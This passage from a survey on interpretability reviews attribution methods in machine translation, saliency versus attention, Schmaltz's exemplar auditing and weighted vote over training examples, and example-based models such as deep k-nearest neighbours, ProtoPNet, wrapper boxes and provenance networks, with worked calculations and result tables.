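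These are tests of plausibility. Mihaila defends this choice by citing problems with deletion tests, such as unnatural inputs and redundant evidence. But ExpNet's training discourages it from highlighting an irrelevant word, even if BERT relied on that word.

### Maps as hints for a translation model

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, evaluated eight attribution methods without using deletion or human judgement. They used the methods to map how the source words in a translation relate to the target words, then trained a new translation model, the student, with these maps inserted into its attention scores. They reasoned that a map should help the student if it captures how the original model connects the two sentences.

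The table shows BLEU scores for translation into English when Nourbakhsh and colleagues multiplied the attention scores in the student's encoder by the map. Multiplication was usually the most effective of the four ways of combining them. The maps come from Marian-MT, a translation model with 74 million parameters. Value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the representations at other positions change.

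| Map | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Random numbers | 23.0 | 24.9 | 38.0 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |

Attention and value zeroing clearly performed best. They also performed best when the student had to reproduce Marian-MT's translations instead of human ones, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. With maps from mBART, a larger model, value zeroing performed best. mBART's attention maps put a high weight on the last source token for every target word, and using them made German translations worse with three of the four ways of combining them.

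The result also depended on where the maps were applied. In the student's cross-attention, which connects the translation to the source sentence, most maps made translations worse. Multiplying by attention maps there lowered BLEU by 7.2 points for French and 14.5 for Arabic. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that a fixed map no longer matches the student's translation once its wording departs from the original translation.

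Even during testing, the student received maps computed from the translation it was supposed to produce. These maps contained hints about the answer, so the large gains don't mean that the student became a much better translator. The test measures how well a student can use those hints, which favours maps that resemble attention. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reproduce each kind of map and checked how often it found the three highest-scored source words. Across methods, this success rate correlated with the student's BLEU score at 0.88 to 0.97. Gradient methods were also at a disadvantage because their maps contained the size of each effect but not its sign.

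### The argument for saliency methods

An earlier comparison in translation had the opposite result. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, cite work by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods matched words between languages better than attention did. Saliency methods score each input by its effect on the output, using gradients, relevance propagation or deletion, and they also work on models without attention.

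Bastings and Filippova argue that people who use attention as an explanation usually want to find the inputs that mattered most to a prediction, and that the user is usually a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods were designed for that goal. They generally take into account the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle, after the words' vectors may already have mixed. Bastings and Filippova also ask why researchers who judge attention by comparing it with gradients don't use the gradients in the first place.

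They also distinguish two things that gradients can measure. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the input changed, and saliency is how much the input contributed to the output. For the function 3x at x = 0, the sensitivity is 3, but the saliency is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the saliency in this case.

Even that product can fail when a function levels off. Take a function that equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 3 its gradient is 0, so input times gradient gives 0, although the output would fall to 0 without the input. Integrated Gradients handles this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline b to the input:

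IG = (x − b) × average gradient between b and x

From a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so IG = 3 × 1/3 = 1, the full change in the output. From a baseline of 1, IG is 0. Both answers are correct for their baseline, but a heat map doesn't show which baseline its maker chose. For a sentence, there is also no obvious "empty" input to use as the baseline.

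### Faults of saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any particular method, and they acknowledge that some saliency methods are unreliable and that deletion can produce inputs unlike the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists further problems. It cites a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Attackers can also produce arbitrary saliency maps while hardly changing the prediction, much as attention maps were manipulated in the earlier debate.

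Liu and colleagues found that the reliability of an attribution method depends heavily on the model. Input times gradient had the wrong sign in 12.1 percent of cases on simpler models but in 50.1 percent on transformers, which was worse than random scores. The advice to replace attention with saliency methods therefore suits transformers less well than the recurrent classifiers Bastings and Filippova mostly had in mind. On transformers, the best method combined attention with gradients.

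Like heat maps, every method in this section also relies on a linearity assumption and scores each word separately. In "not bad", however, neither word alone explains why the phrase is positive. Bastings and Filippova call such a list of scores an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

### Attention as a cheap signal

Attention weights have a clear practical advantage because the model computes them anyway. Bastings and Filippova (2020) considered this advantage minor, since gradients are still very efficient to compute, taking one line of code and one backward pass.

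The saving is larger for large language models with long inputs. On Llama 3.1 8B, AT2 was more than twice as fast as one forward pass and eight times as fast as one backward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights because fast attention software hadn't stored them. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, it was also more accurate than the gradient method. However, that method used only the size of the gradient, which Bastings and Filippova would call sensitivity, and the tests didn't include AttnLRP or Integrated Gradients. So there is good evidence that AT2 is fast, but not that it is more accurate than the best saliency methods.

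For some uses, a quick and roughly correct ranking is enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had models answer questions from HotpotQA, where two passages contain the necessary facts and most of the others are distractions. They used AT2 to find the passages that influenced each first answer, deleted the rest and asked again. The new answers were better on average over 4,000 questions, and the improvement was larger than when they chose passages using average attention or 32 deletions per answer.

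## Rewriting a prediction as a weighted vote of training examples

Attribution methods explain a prediction by scoring the words of the input. One can also explain a prediction by pointing to similar cases, as a teacher might justify marking "informations" wrong by showing an earlier essay with the same mistake. Schmaltz (2021), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, developed this idea mainly on networks that detect grammatical errors. The method matches each word of a new sentence to words in labelled training sentences, then approximates the network's prediction with a weighted vote of the closest matches.

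### Why turn to the training data?

Schmaltz sees tracing a prediction back to particular parameters as "a lost cause, in general", because a network has millions of parameters or more and they are non-identifiable, meaning that different settings can produce the same predictions. The number of parameters is the bigger obstacle, since many equivalent settings only reorder or rescale the same units. Labelled examples are easier to work with because people can read them, check their labels and correct the wrong ones.

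Schmaltz also argues that attention-style scores are not enough. The evidence comes from a task that Rei and Søgaard (2018) used in *Zero-Shot Sequence Labeling* to compare attention with gradients. Researchers train a network only to predict whether a sentence contains an error, then check whether its word scores pick out the wrong words. The sentences come from exams taken by English learners.

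| Network and source of word scores | F1 for sentences | F1 for words |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 58.3 | 23.4 |
| Recurrent network, gradients | 85.1 | 21.7 |
| The same recurrent network, attention | 85.1 | 28.3 |
| Convolution over BERT, three to five words at a time | 86.4 | 37.4 |
| Convolution over BERT, one word at a time | 86.3 | 41.5 |

The two BERT-based networks judge sentences equally well, but their word-level F1 scores are 37.4 and 41.5. Schmaltz concludes that attention-style scores are useful but insufficient for analysing predictions, and that one also needs a link to labelled data.

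The numbers support the narrower conclusion that accuracy on sentences doesn't reveal how well the word scores locate errors. F1 for words compares the scores with human corrections, so it can't show whether the scores describe what the network relied on. If a network judged sentences by how clumsy they were overall, faithful word scores would do badly on this test. Some of the gap probably also comes from the width of the convolution. A filter that covers five words gives all five the same credit, and the network with wide filters flagged many more words, with a recall of 61.8 percent and a precision of only 26.8 percent.

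### Splitting a sentence's score among its words

The rest of the method uses the network that processes one word at a time. BERT, whose parameters stay fixed, produces a vector for each word in context, and Schmaltz joins this to an ordinary word vector. A convolutional layer then applies 1,000 filters, each turning a word's joined vector into one number. For each filter, the network keeps only the highest value in the sentence, or 0 if all values are negative. It adds up these 1,000 values with learned weights to get one score for "error" and another for "no error".

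Each maximum comes from a single word, so that word can take the credit for it. The score of word n is

s_n = Σ_m w_m · g_m · [word n supplied the maximum of filter m] + b

g_m is the maximum of filter m, and w_m is its weight for "error" minus its weight for "no error". The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and b is a constant. The network flags a word as an error if its score is positive.

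Take the words "some informations" and two filters, with invented numbers and b = −0.5:

| Filter | Value at "some" | Value at "informations" | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

Filter 1 reaches its maximum at "informations", so that word's score is 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. Filter 2 reaches its maximum at "some", so that word's score is −0.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 = −1.0. The network flags only "informations".

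These scores add up to the sentence's score, except that the sum includes b once for every word. But they describe only the last step, after BERT has already mixed information between words. They also don't show how the sentence's score would change if we deleted a word. If we deleted "informations" and the vector for "some" stayed the same, "some" would supply the maximum of filter 1, and the filter's contribution would fall from 3.0 to 0.75 instead of to zero.

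The word scores can also help people study a whole dataset. In the training sentences with errors, the words with the highest average scores were mostly misspellings such as "wating" and "noize". In another experiment, Schmaltz trained a network to distinguish film reviews from copies that crowd workers had edited to reverse their sentiment. Its accuracy was about 80 percent. The word "not" was about as common in the originals as in the edited copies, but its scores pointed strongly to editing, a difference that word counts alone would not show.

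### Matching words and rejecting mismatches

A word's exemplar vector consists of the 1,000 filter values at its position. Schmaltz stores this vector for every word in the support set, together with the sentence, the network's score for the word and the correct label. The support set is usually the training set, here about 28,700 sentences. For each word of a new sentence, a search finds the closest stored vector by Euclidean distance.

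In one test sentence, a learner wrote "There are some informations". The closest match for "informations" was the same word in the training phrase "all the informations you need to know", at a distance of 34.0. For the wrong preposition in "an answer at this question", the closest match came from "reply at your question", at a distance of 63.3.

Matches can also help explain a missed error. The network failed to flag "Palace" in "booked in Palace Hotel", where "the" is missing. The closest match was "Circle" in "to the Circle Theatre", which has the article. This suggests that the filters didn't detect the difference.

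Schmaltz turns the matches into a rule called exemplar auditing. The system accepts an error flag only if the network also flags the closest match and that match comes from a sentence that really contains an error. A person can then check the rejected cases. The next table shows the effect on three networks. One learned only from sentence labels. Another had additional training that pushes at least one word's score below zero in every sentence, and at least one above zero in sentences with errors. The third also learned from word labels. F0.5 combines precision and recall but weights precision more heavily, on the assumption that grammar checker users particularly dislike false alarms.

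| Network | Precision, before and after | Recall, before and after | F0.5, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence labels | 47.7 → 56.8 | 36.7 → 26.7 | 45.0 → 46.4 |
| Sentence labels, extra constraint | 54.9 → 63.9 | 29.1 → 20.0 | 46.6 → 44.4 |
| Word labels | 75.0 → 85.2 | 31.4 → 21.9 | 58.7 → 53.9 |

The rule can only remove flags, so recall can't rise. Precision rose by 9 to 10 points in each network, but F0.5 improved in only one.

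Schmaltz and Beam (2020), in *Exemplar Auditing for Multi-Label Biomedical Text Classification*, applied the same idea to a network that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. They object that attention gives no clear way to judge how far a new case reflects the training data. For each predicted code, their system retrieves up to four cases, the closest match for each possible outcome: the network correctly assigned the code, correctly left it out, wrongly assigned it or wrongly left it out. A doctor can then see whether the new case looks more like those the network got right or those it got wrong.

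### The weighted vote

Exemplar auditing leaves the network's remaining predictions unchanged. Schmaltz goes further and replaces the prediction with a vote of the K closest matches:

vote = β + Σ_k w_k · (tanh(s_k) + γ · y_k)

w_k = exp(−d_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(−d_j / τ)

In this formula, s_k is the network's own score for neighbour k, d_k is the distance to that neighbour, and tanh scales the score to between −1 and 1. The label y_k is 1 for "error" and −1 for "no error". This label describes the neighbour's whole sentence unless labels for individual words are available. If the vote is positive, the new word counts as an error.

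Suppose a word has two neighbours at distances 1 and 2, and the temperature τ is 1. Then e⁻¹ = 0.368 and e⁻² = 0.135, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Let γ be 0.6 and β be −0.1, and suppose the neighbours have these scores and labels:

| Neighbour | Weight | Network's score | tanh of score | Label | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer | 0.73 | 2.0 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.73 × (0.96 + 0.6) = 1.14 |
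| Farther | 0.27 | −1.0 | −0.76 | −1 | 0.27 × (−0.76 − 0.6) = −0.37 |

The vote is 1.14 − 0.37 − 0.1 = 0.68 (up to rounding), so the word counts as an error. If the closer neighbour's label is wrong and someone corrects it to −1, the vote falls to −0.20 and the prediction changes without any retraining.

Only β, γ and τ have to be learned. Schmaltz fitted them to reproduce the network's output rather than the correct labels, and used eight neighbours. Using twenty-five neighbours was only slightly better for some networks, and a shorter list is easier to read.

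The weights w_k come from a softmax and add up to 1, so they are attention weights over training examples instead of input words. Like attention weights over words, they are not unique. Each neighbour contributes a single number to the average, so keeping the vote fixed puts one constraint on the weights, and adding up to 1 puts another. Eight weights can therefore change in at least 8 − 1 − 1 = 6 independent directions without affecting the vote.

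Schmaltz also found that the vote reproduced the networks' predictions about as well when all eight neighbours counted equally as when closer neighbours counted more. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised a similar objection to attention in classifiers that perform as well with equal attention weights. There is therefore little reason to make much of the difference between neighbour weights of 0.3 and 0.1.

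### How closely the vote matches the network

Schmaltz compared the vote with the networks on 14,867 words from 972 held-out sentences. In the table, agreement F0.5 treats the words the network flagged as the correct answers. The last two columns compare the network and the vote with the actual errors.

| Network | Words with the same answer | Agreement F0.5 | Network's F0.5 | Vote's F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
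| Sentence labels | 94.3% | 76.4 | 44.9 | 48.1 |
| Sentence labels, extra constraint | 96.5% | 76.9 | 49.6 | 52.9 |
| Word labels | 97.0% | 75.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |

The vote agrees with the networks on 94 to 97 percent of words, but high agreement is easy to reach because most words are correct and the networks flag few words as errors. Judging by their precision and recall on the test set, the three networks flag about 12, 8 and 6 percent of words. A rule that always answered "no error" would therefore agree with them on roughly 88, 92 and 94 percent. The vote still disagrees with the networks about half as often as this rule does.

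Agreement F0.5 is more informative because it depends on the flagged words. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 76 would mean that the vote misses about a quarter of the words the network flags, and that the network does not flag about a quarter of the words the vote flags.

These figures may also be slightly optimistic, because Schmaltz used the same sentences to choose the number of neighbours and the stopping point for training.

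The vote found real errors at least about as well as the networks did, so it is a reasonable substitute for them. But this is weak evidence about whether it explains them. A perfect copy of a network would make the same mistakes and so have exactly the same F0.5.

Schmaltz and Rasooly (2022), in *Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations*, extended the vote to more than two classes and used 25 neighbours. The vote was again about as accurate as the original networks. Both were 93 percent accurate on film reviews and 77 percent accurate on a protein test set, where the task is to predict the local structure around each amino acid.

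### Adding examples without retraining

A grammar checker trained on students' essays may flag correct sentences in professional writing. To simulate this problem, Schmaltz added 2,000 error-free sentences from news articles to the test set. The F0.5 score of the network trained on sentence labels fell from 45.0 to 23.8.

Schmaltz then added 50,000 other news sentences to the support set, all labelled as error-free. The networks' parameters stayed the same.

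| Network | F0.5 of network | F0.5 of vote, original support set | F0.5 of vote, with news sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence labels | 23.8 | 26.3 | 40.3 |
| Sentence labels, extra constraint | 25.8 | 27.0 | 46.3 |
| Word labels | 40.4 | 41.0 | 52.6 |

For the network trained on sentence labels, the larger support set raised the vote's F0.5 from 26.3 to 40.3. Retraining that network on the news sentences raised its own F0.5 only to 28.6. Schmaltz suggests that the retraining data contained too many error-free sentences. In an earlier version of the paper, Schmaltz (2019) notes that giving the training sentences different weights might have helped, so the comparison doesn't show that retraining has to fail.

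The earlier version also separates the effect of the labels from that of the additional matches by applying exemplar auditing to the constrained network with the news sentences in the support set. F0.5 was 27.8 when the rule required only that the network also flag the closest match, and rose to 42.3 when the match also had to come from a sentence with an error. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from the labels of the stored sentences.

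This was a fairly easy test of updating, because every news sentence had the same label. The filters only had to distinguish news from students' essays for the vote to suppress flags in the news. Correcting a mistaken grammar rule within the essays would be harder, since the relevant matches would have to share the rule and not just the style. The update also reduced the vote's recall from 35.5 to 30.9 percent.

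Schmaltz also tested exemplar auditing on film reviews, where the task was to find the words that made a review positive. Word labels in the support set improved the results there too, even without the news shortcut. With a network trained only on original reviews, F0.5 on those reviews rose from 10.5 to 16.9 when the rule used only the label of the match's whole review, and to 34.7 when it required the match's word label to be positive.

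### Does the vote explain the network?

The vote justifies a prediction only partly by labelled data, because it also includes the network's own predictions for the neighbours. In the example with two neighbours, these predictions contribute 0.50 to the vote and the labels contribute 0.28. The explanation is therefore partly that the network flagged this word because it flagged similar words, without explaining why it flagged those.

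This matters most for the networks trained on sentence labels. In a sentence with one error, the correct words have the same label as the wrong one, so the vote has to rely largely on the network's own scores to tell them apart.

The distances are also hard to interpret because they come from BERT and the filters, which remain opaque. A reader can't tell from a distance of 34.0 whether two words are similar in spelling, grammar or topic. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that users are unlikely to accept a similar case as an explanation if they can't understand why it counts as similar. The match for "informations" is convincing because it is the same word with the same mistake, but a person supplied that reason after seeing the match.

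The distances also bring back the problem that the method was supposed to avoid, because non-identifiable parameters can change which training examples appear in the explanation. For example, if a test word has filter values (1, 1) and two training words have (2, 1) and (1, 3), their distances from the test word are 1 and 2, so (2, 1) is the closest match. Multiplying everything in the first filter by 4 and dividing its output weights by 4 leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but the vectors become (4, 1), (8, 1) and (4, 3). The distances are now 4 and 2, so the other training word is closest.

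Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested several ways to choose a similar training example. One test checked whether the choice depends on what the network has learned. Euclidean distance in the network's last hidden layer passed, because replacing the trained network with a random one changed the ranking of examples. Distance between raw inputs fails because it ignores the network. But the closest example in the last layer had the predicted class only 88 percent of the time on average. In the other 12 percent, the explanation would support the prediction with an example from a different class, such as classifying a picture as a cat because it resembles a dog.

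Comparing the direction of two examples' loss gradients selected an example of the matching class 99.6 percent of the time. This method has an advantage on a test of matching classes because the gradients depend on the examples' labels. Hanawa and colleagues also intend the test only as a minimum requirement for plausibility. Schmaltz's rule rejects class mismatches.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the network used the neighbours. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss "fidelity", which measures how well an explanatory model reproduces another model's decisions. Fidelity tests faithfulness only if models that make the same predictions reach them in the same way, an assumption already doubtful in the dispute over attention. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the same objection to explanatory models in general, because an explanatory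 model that performs almost identically to the original might use completely different features. It suggests calling such models summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

The news sentences can dominate the vote for a new word even though the network never trained on them, so they can't have affected its parameters. Finding out which examples did affect the parameters requires a different method, which estimates how the prediction would change if the network had trained on other data.

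Schmaltz was more cautious in the earlier version of the paper, which had exemplar auditing but not the vote. In a footnote, Schmaltz called the approach "not suitable for model explainability in the formal sense" because the parameters are non-identifiable, and recommended it as a tool for analysing models and data. In the published version, Schmaltz called the vote an interpretable substitute for the network.

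### Where the vote and the network disagree

Schmaltz responds to doubts about the approximation by arguing that its failures follow a pattern. The vote and the network tend to disagree on words that one or both of them get wrong. On the held-out sentences, stronger votes more often matched both the network's predictions and the correct labels.

Schmaltz and Rasooly report the same tendency and measure a related one on proteins. They count how many neighbours in a row, starting from the closest, have a correct prediction that matches the vote's answer. The vote was right 57 percent of the time when the closest neighbour failed this test and 96 percent of the time when all 25 passed. Each group contained a little under a quarter of the cases.

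The neighbours can therefore help flag unreliable predictions. Schmaltz tried this on the test set that included news sentences, with only students' essays in the support set. The system answered only when the vote was strong and the closest match was near and had the right label. For the network trained on sentence labels, these conditions raised the vote's F0.5 from 26.3 to 67.4, but the system answered for only 5 percent of the words. Leaving out only the news sentences would have brought the score back to about 47, so the conditions also removed unreliable answers about the essays.

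Similar limits were applied to a film-review network, which classified 78 percent of 4,750 Twitter messages correctly, although they look very different from film reviews. Under the strictest limits, the system answered for only one of the messages, and its answer was correct.

A strong vote can still be wrong. Schmaltz tested the constrained network on the test set with news, with no news in the support set. Of the strongest quarter of the vote's error flags, only 51 percent were correct, compared with 43 percent for the strongest quarter of the network's own flags.

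The pattern of disagreements is also weak evidence that the vote works like the network, because almost any fairly accurate approximation would produce the same pattern. If the network's score for a word is 0.1, a small error in the approximation can change the answer, whereas a score of 5 leaves much more room for error. Predictions with scores near zero also tend to be wrong most often. A model that used entirely different features could therefore disagree with the network in the same places.

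Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to judge faithfulness by degree. The distances and votes could still help with this, because they can identify words for which the approximation is likely to match the network's answer. Testing whether it also matches the network's reasoning would take other evidence. For example, one could change the features that two matched words seem to share and check whether the network's prediction changes as expected.

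Schmaltz and Rasooly use the weighted vote in place of the original network's prediction, so they don't need to explain how the network reached that prediction. The neighbours, weights and labels are then part of the computation that produces the answer, and changing a label has exactly the effect calculated from the formula. BERT still determines the distances, and the original network still supplies its scores for the neighbours. The activation function that Schmaltz proposed in 2025 builds the matching into the model itself.

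## Models that predict through their training examples

Schmaltz's weighted vote approximates a network that has already made its prediction, so the two can disagree. Several designs avoid this, at least in part, by using the vote itself as the prediction. The examples shown to the user are then the ones that decided the answer, so the last step of the explanation is faithful by construction.

### Deep k-nearest neighbours

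Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, kept trained image networks but changed how they choose an answer. At every layer, their method finds the 75 training images whose representations are most similar to the new image's. For each possible label j, it then computes the nonconformity α(j), which is the number of these neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j.

To judge whether a count is high, the method compares it with the counts for several hundred labelled images held out from training:

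p(j) = share of held-out images whose nonconformity is at least α(j)

The label with the largest p becomes the prediction, and its p is the prediction's credibility.

Suppose a network has two layers and the method looks up a handwritten digit's five nearest neighbours in each. Nine of the ten neighbours are 4s and one is a 9, so the nonconformity α is 1 for "4" and 9 for "9". If 40 of 100 held-out images have a nonconformity of 1 or more, and none reaches 9, then p is 0.40 for "4" and 0 for "9". The method answers "4" with a credibility of 0.40, which means that 40 percent of the held-out images fitted the training data no better than this one. It doesn't mean that the answer has a 40 percent chance of being right.

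The change hardly affected accuracy, which went from 99.2 to 99.1 percent on handwritten digits, from 90.6 to 90.9 on house numbers and from 93.4 to 93.6 on traffic signs. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the digit network pictures of letters, the softmax probability of its answer averaged 33 percent, while the credibility averaged 6 percent. The two numbers are on different scales, but a credibility of 6 percent clearly indicates that the training data contains little like the input.

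Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to investigate a known mistake. A widely used network classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Earlier researchers had linked this mistake to racial bias. The ten nearest training images showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. Papernot and McDaniel suspected that the ball mattered too and cropped it out. The prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images showed white tennis players on grass.

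The neighbours were useful here because they suggested an experiment. But they all came from the class the network had already predicted, so they couldn't have been evidence against that prediction, and they played no part in making it. When the neighbours do determine the prediction, a complete explanation is long, and for a network with four layers it would consist of 300 labels.

### Prototype networks

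Another way to shorten the explanation is to compare each input with a fixed set of examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, a network that recognises bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. It divides the image into a 7-by-7 grid and computes a vector for each position. It also has ten prototypes for each of 200 species. If D is the distance between a prototype and the closest of the 49 vectors, their similarity is

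similarity = ln((D² + 1) / (D² + ε))

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.40, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69. A final layer multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds them up for each species.

The prototypes start training as free vectors. A later step replaces each one with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so every prototype corresponds to a real patch. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the network computed similarities of 6.499 with a prototypical head and 4.392 with a prototypical wing. With weights of 1, the two similarities would add 10.891 to that species' score.

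On cropped photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same networks without prototypes. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 percent but tripled the number of prototypes from 2,000 to 6,000. Chen and colleagues argue that attention models show only which parts of an image a network attends to, while ProtoPNet also shows what those parts resemble.

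The first half of that explanation has the same weakness as attention maps. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) point out that these networks match prototypes against information from the entire image, because the vector at each grid position can draw on pixels elsewhere. A box around the bird's head therefore marks the vector's position but doesn't show what the vector contains. Their proposed design limits how much of the image each vector can draw on.

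The resemblance is also hard to interpret. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, surveyed 53 papers on such models, only two of which dealt with text. They note that people can't tell from a match whether the network compared shape, colour or texture. In one example, a related model gave prototypes similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993, though they may look quite different to people. Many prototypes are also redundant. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, try to reduce this redundancy by clustering the features of large pretrained vision models.

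### Wrapper boxes

Su, Li and Lease, in *Wrapper Boxes* (2024), applied a simpler design to text. They fine-tune a language model as usual, then take each training text's vector from the layer before the output and give these vectors to one of three classical models:

- The nearest-neighbour model takes a majority vote among the closest training texts.
- The decision tree sorts a text through a series of yes-or-no conditions into a group, or leaf, and uses the majority label of the training texts in that leaf.
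- The clustering model divides the training texts into two or three clusters and uses the majority label of the cluster whose centre is closest.

A wrapper box makes its own predictions without trying to copy the language model's. Its examples explain the wrapper's decision, and Su, Li and Lease don't claim that the examples explain the original model's. In a preprint of the paper, *Interpretable by Design* (2023), they also note that searching every layer, as deep k-nearest neighbours does, takes a lot of time and storage.

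They tested three language models on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements, and on e-SNLI, an extended version of the SNLI sentence pairs. The table shows the results for DeBERTa, the most accurate of the three.

| Final step | Accuracy, ToxiGen | Toxic statements found | Accuracy, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original output layer | 82.8% | 73.9% | 91.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 68.3% | 91.0% |
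| Decision tree | 82.6% | 62.1% | 91.9% |
| Clusters | 82.2% | 69.4% | 90.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, partly because about three quarters of the ToxiGen statements are harmless. The decision tree detected a smaller share of the toxic statements, by 12 percentage points, but offset this with fewer false alarms. Someone choosing a hate speech filter might care more about that difference than about accuracy.

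An explanation is complete if it shows every training example the model used for a decision, but a large number of examples overwhelms the reader. Showing only some of them makes the explanation simpler but less faithful. A model that uses fewer examples can be explained both simply and faithfully, though it may be less accurate.

In the clustering model, for example, the centres of the clusters are averages that correspond to no real text, so a complete explanation would have to include a whole cluster, which can contain thousands of texts. Su, Li and Lease nevertheless describe the model as reducing the training set to two or three examples.

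### Removing examples to change a decision

Someone who wants to contest a decision might ask which training examples it depended on. Su, Li and Lease therefore searched for a set of training examples whose removal would change the decision.

With nearest neighbours, we can follow this by hand. Suppose the five closest texts are labelled, in order, toxic, toxic, harmless, toxic and harmless, and the model predicts the majority label of the closest three. It predicts "toxic" by two to one. If we remove the closest text, the fourth joins the closest three and the majority is still toxic. If we also remove the second, the closest three are harmless, toxic and harmless, and the prediction changes to "harmless".

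The next table shows how often each search succeeded for DeBERTa's representations, and the median number of examples removed when it did. Su, Li and Lease also included two earlier search methods by Yang and colleagues for comparison. Those methods work on logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features.

| Model | Decisions changed, ToxiGen | Examples removed | Decisions changed, e-SNLI | Examples removed |
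|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 211 | 100% | 77.5 |
| Decision tree | 12.0% | 24 | 3.2% | 89 |
| Clusters | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |
| Logistic regression, fast search | 27.1% | 51 | 0.4% | 76,446.5 |
| Logistic regression, slow search | 26.5% | 33 | 0.1% | 2 |

Nearest neighbours was bound to score perfectly, because removing examples with the predicted label must eventually change the vote. The number of examples removed is more informative. The median for ToxiGen was 211, so a typical decision didn't depend on a few texts, and a user could hardly contest it by disputing one label. For the clustering model, the search had to remove most of the ToxiGen training data.

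Su, Li and Lease also acknowledge that removing an example from the vote doesn't undo its effect on DeBERTa's representations, which the model learned from all the training examples. The test shows how the wrapper's decision would change if it ignored certain examples, which can differ from how it would change if those examples had never been used in training.

### Provenance networks

A network can also learn to identify a training example directly. *Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Madan Gopal and Lewis, 2025) describes an image classifier with one output for each training image. In the single-branch version, the network selects the index of a training image for each input and predicts that image's label.

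A network trained only to identify each training image by its index memorises the images and does badly on new ones. Kayyam and colleagues therefore sometimes replaced the correct index during training with the index of a random image from the same class. A mixing rate α sets how often this happens. At α = 0 the network only memorises, and at α = 1 it learns only the classes and can no longer identify individual images.

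They also built a version with two branches, one that predicts the class and one that identifies a training image. The table compares the accuracy of the predicted classes.

| Dataset | One branch, α = 0 | One branch, α = 0.5 | Two branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 84.6% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 30.3% | 65.1% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 8.0% | 17.0% | 37.1% |
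| Stanford Dogs (breeds) | 8.4% | 9.3% | 82.6% |

Only the single-branch version derives its prediction from the example it shows, and it works well only on easy datasets. The two-branch version is more accurate because its prediction doesn't depend on the example, which is again only shown alongside it. The example can also belong to a different class from the one predicted. In a two-branch network trained on 30 percent of MNIST, the class branch was right for 98.9 percent of test images, but the first image from the other branch had the correct class for only 79.7 percent.

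Even in the single-branch version, the claim that a particular training image decided the answer is weak. The network has learned a set of weights for each index, as an ordinary classifier does for each class, and it doesn't compare the input with the training image when it predicts. Also, at α = 0.5, half of the training targets were random members of the class.

These networks also grow with the training set. For the 60,000 images of MNIST, the last layer has 2,048 × 60,000 = 122,880,000 weights, out of about 129 million parameters in total. For a million training images, that layer would need about 2 billion weights. Kayyam and colleagues suggest indexing only a representative subset of the images, which worked well on MNIST, but the network then can't use the omitted images as explanations.

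### Using training examples to set confidence

The activation function that Schmaltz proposed in 2025 gives training examples a different role. A linear layer still chooses the label, while matches in the training set determine how confident the model is. The function replaces softmax and turns the scores z into probabilities:

SDM(z)_i = (2 + q)^(d · z_i) / Σ_c (2 + q)^(d · z_c)

SDM stands for similarity, distance and magnitude. The similarity q is the count from Schmaltz and Rasooly's protein tests. It is the number of training examples in a row, starting from the closest, that the model predicts correctly and with the same label it predicts for the input. If the fourth-closest example is the first to fail, q is 3. The magnitude is the score z.

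The distance d lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how far away the closest training example is, compared with the same distance for held-out examples. If the closest training example is farther away than it is for 90 percent of the held-out examples of one class and 80 percent of those of the other, the values for the two classes are 0.1 and 0.2, and d is the smaller one, 0.1. If it is farther away than for all the held-out examples, d is 0.

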